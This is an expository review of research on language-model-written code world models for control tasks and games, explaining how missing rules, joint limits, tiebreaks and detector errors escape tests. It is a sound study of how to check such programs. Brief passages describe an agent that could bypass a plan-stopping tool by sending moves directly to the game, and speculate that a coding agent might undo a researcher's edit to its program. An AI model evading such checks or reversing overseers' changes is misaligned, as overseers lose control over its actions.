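In *VisualPatchWorld*, a whole group of programs shared one visibly wrong rule. The study covers four simulated control tasks, including Reacher, in which a flat arm with two links must bring its fingertip to a target. The state contains the angles of both joints and the position of the fingertip. The researchers rebuilt six existing methods, among them WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS and PoE-World, and ran each with three language models. Of the 18 resulting programs for Reacher, 17 loaded, and all 17 moved the fingertip as if it were a free point. In simplified form, the wrong rule and the right one look like this:

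```python
# the fingertip as a free point
finger_x = finger_x + a * action[0] + b * action[1]
finger_y = finger_y + c * action[0] + d * action[1]

# the fingertip at the end of a two-link arm
finger_x = link1 * cos(shoulder) + link2 * cos(shoulder + elbow)
finger_y = link1 * sin(shoulder) + link2 * sin(shoulder + elbow)
```

Programs with the wrong rule often fit single steps well, because a short piece of an arc is almost a straight line. Suppose both links are 0.12 metres long and the arm points straight to the right. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, moves the fingertip up by 0.024 metres and left by about a millimetre. A free-point rule that moves the fingertip straight up by 0.024 metres is wrong by only about a millimetre. After 16 such turns, the real arm points almost straight up, with its fingertip 0.24 metres above the shoulder. The free-point rule puts the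 fingertip 0.38 metres above the shoulder and 0.24 metres to the right, almost twice as far away as the arm can reach.

Planning suffered as a result. The planner succeeded in every trial with the true simulator, but in only 49.6% with the best of the 18 programs. Thirteen of the programs were no more useful than one that predicts nothing ever changes, with which the planner succeeded in 16.4% of trials. The rebuilt methods had fewer rounds of repair than some of the originals and no chance to explore, so the originals might have done better.

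A reader who knows mechanics and what the numbers stand for would very probably see the error. The free-point rule computes the fingertip's position without using the joint angles, which cannot be right for an arm. But the state stores those angles under the labels `arm.x` and `arm.y`, which look like positions. One language model called its program a "two-link arm" but still treated the angles as coordinates, and a human reader could make the same mistake. The study did not test any readers.

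The repair separates the form of a rule from its numbers. In a single call, the language model writes six structurally different programs, each with up to 12 named constants such as `link1_len`. An optimiser then fits the constants to the recordings, and the system keeps the program with the smallest error over five steps on held-out recordings. With the language model Qwen3.5, this method chose the correct arm geometry in every run, with link lengths within 3% of the true ones. The named constants should also help a reader, who can compare `link1_len` with the real arm. But fitting only adjusts the constants, so it cannot add a rule that is missing from all six programs. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the arm geometry, and the planner did no better with its program than with the program in which nothing changes.

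A further stage revises the chosen program four times. It gives the language model contact-physics functions that the model has written and tested in advance, along with shapes and limits that other programs extract from the recordings. Averaged over three runs with Qwen3.5, success rose from 88.5% to 98.9% on Reacher and from 12.8% to 92.3% on PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The starting figures are for the method's own one-call programs, not the six older methods.

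### Limits and walls that no line mentions

The gain on Reacher came from adding a missing rule. The elbow of the simulated arm stops at about 2.79 radians, or 160 degrees, in either direction. Two of the one-call programs in *VisualPatchWorld* had the same geometry and almost the same constants, but only one limited the elbow's angle, to 2.77 radians. When the researchers added this limit to the other program, it worked as well as the true simulator. When they removed it from the first, success fell to 82.8%, because the planner chose angles the arm could not reach.

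The difference barely showed in accuracy tests, because the recordings rarely come near the elbow's limit. One set of revised programs had the lowest error on the held-back recordings, but it lacked the limit and succeeded in only 77.2% of trials. A reader wouldn't find a wrong line either, because every line about the geometry is correct. To find the error, the reader would have to ask what stops the elbow and notice that the code includes no limit.

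Sometimes a program contains code that seems to answer such a question but does not. In a task called Two-room, the agent has to pass through a door in a wall, and only 21 of the 892 recorded transitions touch the wall. Of 48 candidate programs, 43 let the agent walk through the wall on every test push, and the other five did not model it either. Two of the candidates were labeled as models of obstacles, but they blocked the agent near the door, the only place where it can cross. A reader checking for the wall might see this blocking code and assume the wall is modeled, without tracing where the code applies. The missing wall did little harm to planning, which still succeeded about 94% of the time, so the scores gave no reason to look for the error.

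### A rule missing from the rulebook

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* deliberately withheld one rule of a game from a language model. The game is a small chess variant, invented by Lehrach and colleagues, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. The experiment added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. The model received the rules without the tiebreak, plus about 40 games played at random under the full rules. The program the model wrote passed if it predicted every transition in those games.

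Random players usually lose a general long before move 100, and the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, a share r of 0.0253. The chance that N random games contain no example of it is

(1 − r)^N,

which is 0.36 for 40 games. Competent players protect their generals. By the study's main estimate the tiebreak decides about half of their games, although in another of its measurements only 27.5% of such games lasted long enough for it to apply.

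The table gives the average score per game against an opponent that plans with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win:

| Rules the player plans with | Programs that passed the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 0.495 |
| Hand-written rules without the tiebreak | – | 0.404 |
| Programs written from the incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |
| Programs written from the complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |

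The hand-written version shows the effect of the missing tiebreak alone, a loss of 0.091 points per game. The language model's programs did worse, perhaps because they also had other faults. When the 40 games included an example of the tiebreak, every program written from the incomplete rules failed the test.

A program with this omission also contains a line that looks correct, which declares a draw after 100 moves. A reader with the same incomplete rules would approve of that line. In a side experiment, Claude Sonnet examined recorded games that contradicted the draw but kept the line because it "already matched the specification". A reader with the full rulebook could quickly find the gap by looking for code that counts the pieces. The study used this kind of inspection to decide whether a program had learned the tiebreak.

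Giving the language model more examples did not lead it to add the missing tiebreak. All 120 programs in another test lacked it, including those that started from 200 games, even though almost every sample of that size would include a tiebreak. Twelve more programs lacked it even though the error messages printed the correct result beside the wrong one. But when the written rules included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. A person who notices that the tiebreak is missing can therefore fix the problem by adding one sentence of English to the rules.

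For a game with a rulebook, the reader can list the rules and note which lines of code implement each one. This works only if the list is independent of what the language model was given. For environments without a rulebook, the reader needs a more general list. *VisualPatchWorld* had each language model write its own before seeing any task, covering 24 standard mechanisms such as jointed arms, friction, collisions and springs. Adding the list to the prompt raised Qwen3-Coder's success on Reacher from 16.4% to 84.4%. The same list could remind a human reader to check how the program handles friction.

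### Does the agent act on the program?

All of this assumes that the agent's behaviour depends on the program. In WorldCoder it does, because the planner runs the program and the agent carries out the plan. Someone who reads the transition and reward functions is therefore reading the predictions behind the agent's planned actions.

A program's rules determine an agent's moves less directly when a language model does the planning. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), which covers games with hidden information, a language model plans with the help of a program that predicts the results of its moves. The model can misread a prediction or give it little weight, and a reader would not be able to see this in the program.

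A coding agent has even more freedom. The agents that Rodionov studied on ARC-AGI-3 keep a description of the game in English and can write short scripts that they run once and never save. Each agent's conversation usually lasts for a whole game, so the agent can also rely on conclusions it never wrote to a file. The controller, a script that sends the agent its prompts, does not check how the world model contributed to any action. Even in the variant with replay tests, the agent is told to plan with its program, but nothing forces it to.

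Rodionov's earlier agent could likewise bypass the tool that stopped a plan at the first wrong prediction, by sending moves directly to the game. Its instructions were to use the tool as early as possible. In the later study, the tool was among the agent's files, but no prompt mentioned it.

A coding agent's program may describe the game accurately but have little to do with the agent's moves. Replaying old games through the program cannot rule this out, because it shows only that the program matches what happened in those games. The possibility is more than theoretical, since agents without a maintained program sometimes scored as well as those with one. Reading the code therefore shows a hypothesis the agent wrote down, but the agent may have based its moves on something else.

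The difference could matter a lot if the program and the language model disagree. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 in a small test environment when it used a verified program, the same as with the true environment. It scored 0.0 when it used a language model's own predictions, while random actions scored 3.8. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the planner looked only two steps ahead with the language model instead of three, and treated any unreadable reply as a prediction that nothing would change. Still, reading the correct program would not have shown how badly an agent would play if it used the language model's predictions instead.

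To measure how much an agent depends on its program, a researcher could pause the agent during the door-and-key game, change the program so that the door never opens, and let the agent continue. If it still fetches the key and walks to the door, its expectation that the door will open came from something other than the program. A coding agent might notice the change and undo it, so the researcher would have to check the file afterwards. A simpler method is to run the agent's own planner at each point in a recorded game and count how often it picks the move that the agent made. Frequent disagreement would show that the program did not determine the agent's moves. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it did, since an agent that understood the game in some other way might choose the same moves.

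### Mistakes outside the transition function

Even when the planner uses the program for every move, other components affect what the agent does. The most basic is the detector, which turns an image into a state. The first detector for Reacher in *VisualPatchWorld* confused the fingertip with the arm's links, and in 76.9% of test frames it reported the elbow bent the wrong way. With this detector, the agent succeeded in only 54.8% of trials despite having an excellent world model. Success rose to 100% when the researchers replaced the detector and left the world model unchanged, so a reader of the transition function would have found nothing to correct.

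A value function, which estimates how good a position is, also shapes the agent's choices. Lehrach and colleagues found that adding one clearly improved play in Bargaining when the agent moved second, though the rules in the program stayed the same. A reader can't check a value function against the rulebook, because the function concerns strategy. Checking it requires knowing how to play the game well, and even an expert may be unsure whether an estimate is wrong or merely unusual.

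In games with hidden information, the functions that determine what a player can see and what might be hidden need their own checks, because tests of transitions never run them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* demonstrates this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the prompt did not mention that the square was hidden, the language model's program predicted every transition correctly, but it determined what a player sees correctly only 2% of the time and listed the possible hidden states correctly only 18% of the time.

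Reading the code might work better than testing it in Beacon, a game invented for the same study. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, which their early moves reveal, and in the last round both guess the other's type. An unsafe move loses at once, so a pair of random players reaches the last round only once in 65,536 games. The researcher wrote a function that infers the opponent's type correctly until the last round and then reverses it. The function made no errors in 8,156 checks on random games, but the agent using it lost all 1,200 games it played. The reversal must appear somewhere in the code, and a reader who came to it would probably ask why the opponent's type should change at the end.

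### Editing and testing after reading

Even when reading alone does not find the mistake, readable code helps people decide what to test and lets them change one rule at a time. For example, engineers who suspect that the elbow limit is missing can search for it, add a line and measure the result.

The contact rules for PushT improved through a series of such tests. The language model's first attempts treated the T-shaped block as a circle. *VisualPatchWorld* tested the model's functions on simple made-up scenes, for example by checking that a push through the middle moves a block without turning it. A function that passed the first seven tests led to success in only 53.1% of trials. When the researchers diagnosed the failures, they found that the function turned the block around the wrong point and ignored some pushes. They added a test for each bug, and the next function to pass all nine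 raised success to 83.1%. A correct rule for how the pusher itself moves raised it to 92.3%.

Standard software tools can also show a reader where to look. A coverage tool records which lines of a program run during its tests. In a world model, it would mark the rules that no recorded transition has used, such as those that WorldCoder invents to reach a goal. In the AlfWorld program, it would mark the complete heating function, which the transition function never calls. A reader could start with these lines, since the agent's experience hasn't tested them. The tool can't mark a missing rule, so the reader would still need the checklist.

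For games, the tests should include competent play. Replacing one of Beacon's 2,000 random test games with a game between good players exposed the faulty function at once. A search that examined the deepest positions first also found the fault, after 17 states. It was quick because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game. In most games, the number of positions would grow much faster.

Correcting a wrong rule can make a program worse. In earlier runs on PushT, the programs had the wrong rule for how the pusher moves, and the optimiser compensated by distorting other constants. In one run, it set friction to −0.13. A reader would see that friction cannot be negative, but the value resulted from an error in a different rule. Correcting only the pusher rule lowered success from an average of 80.0% to 52.0%, because the contact rules were still distorted to offset the old error. Success rose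 to 88.4% only after the researchers also replaced the contact rules.
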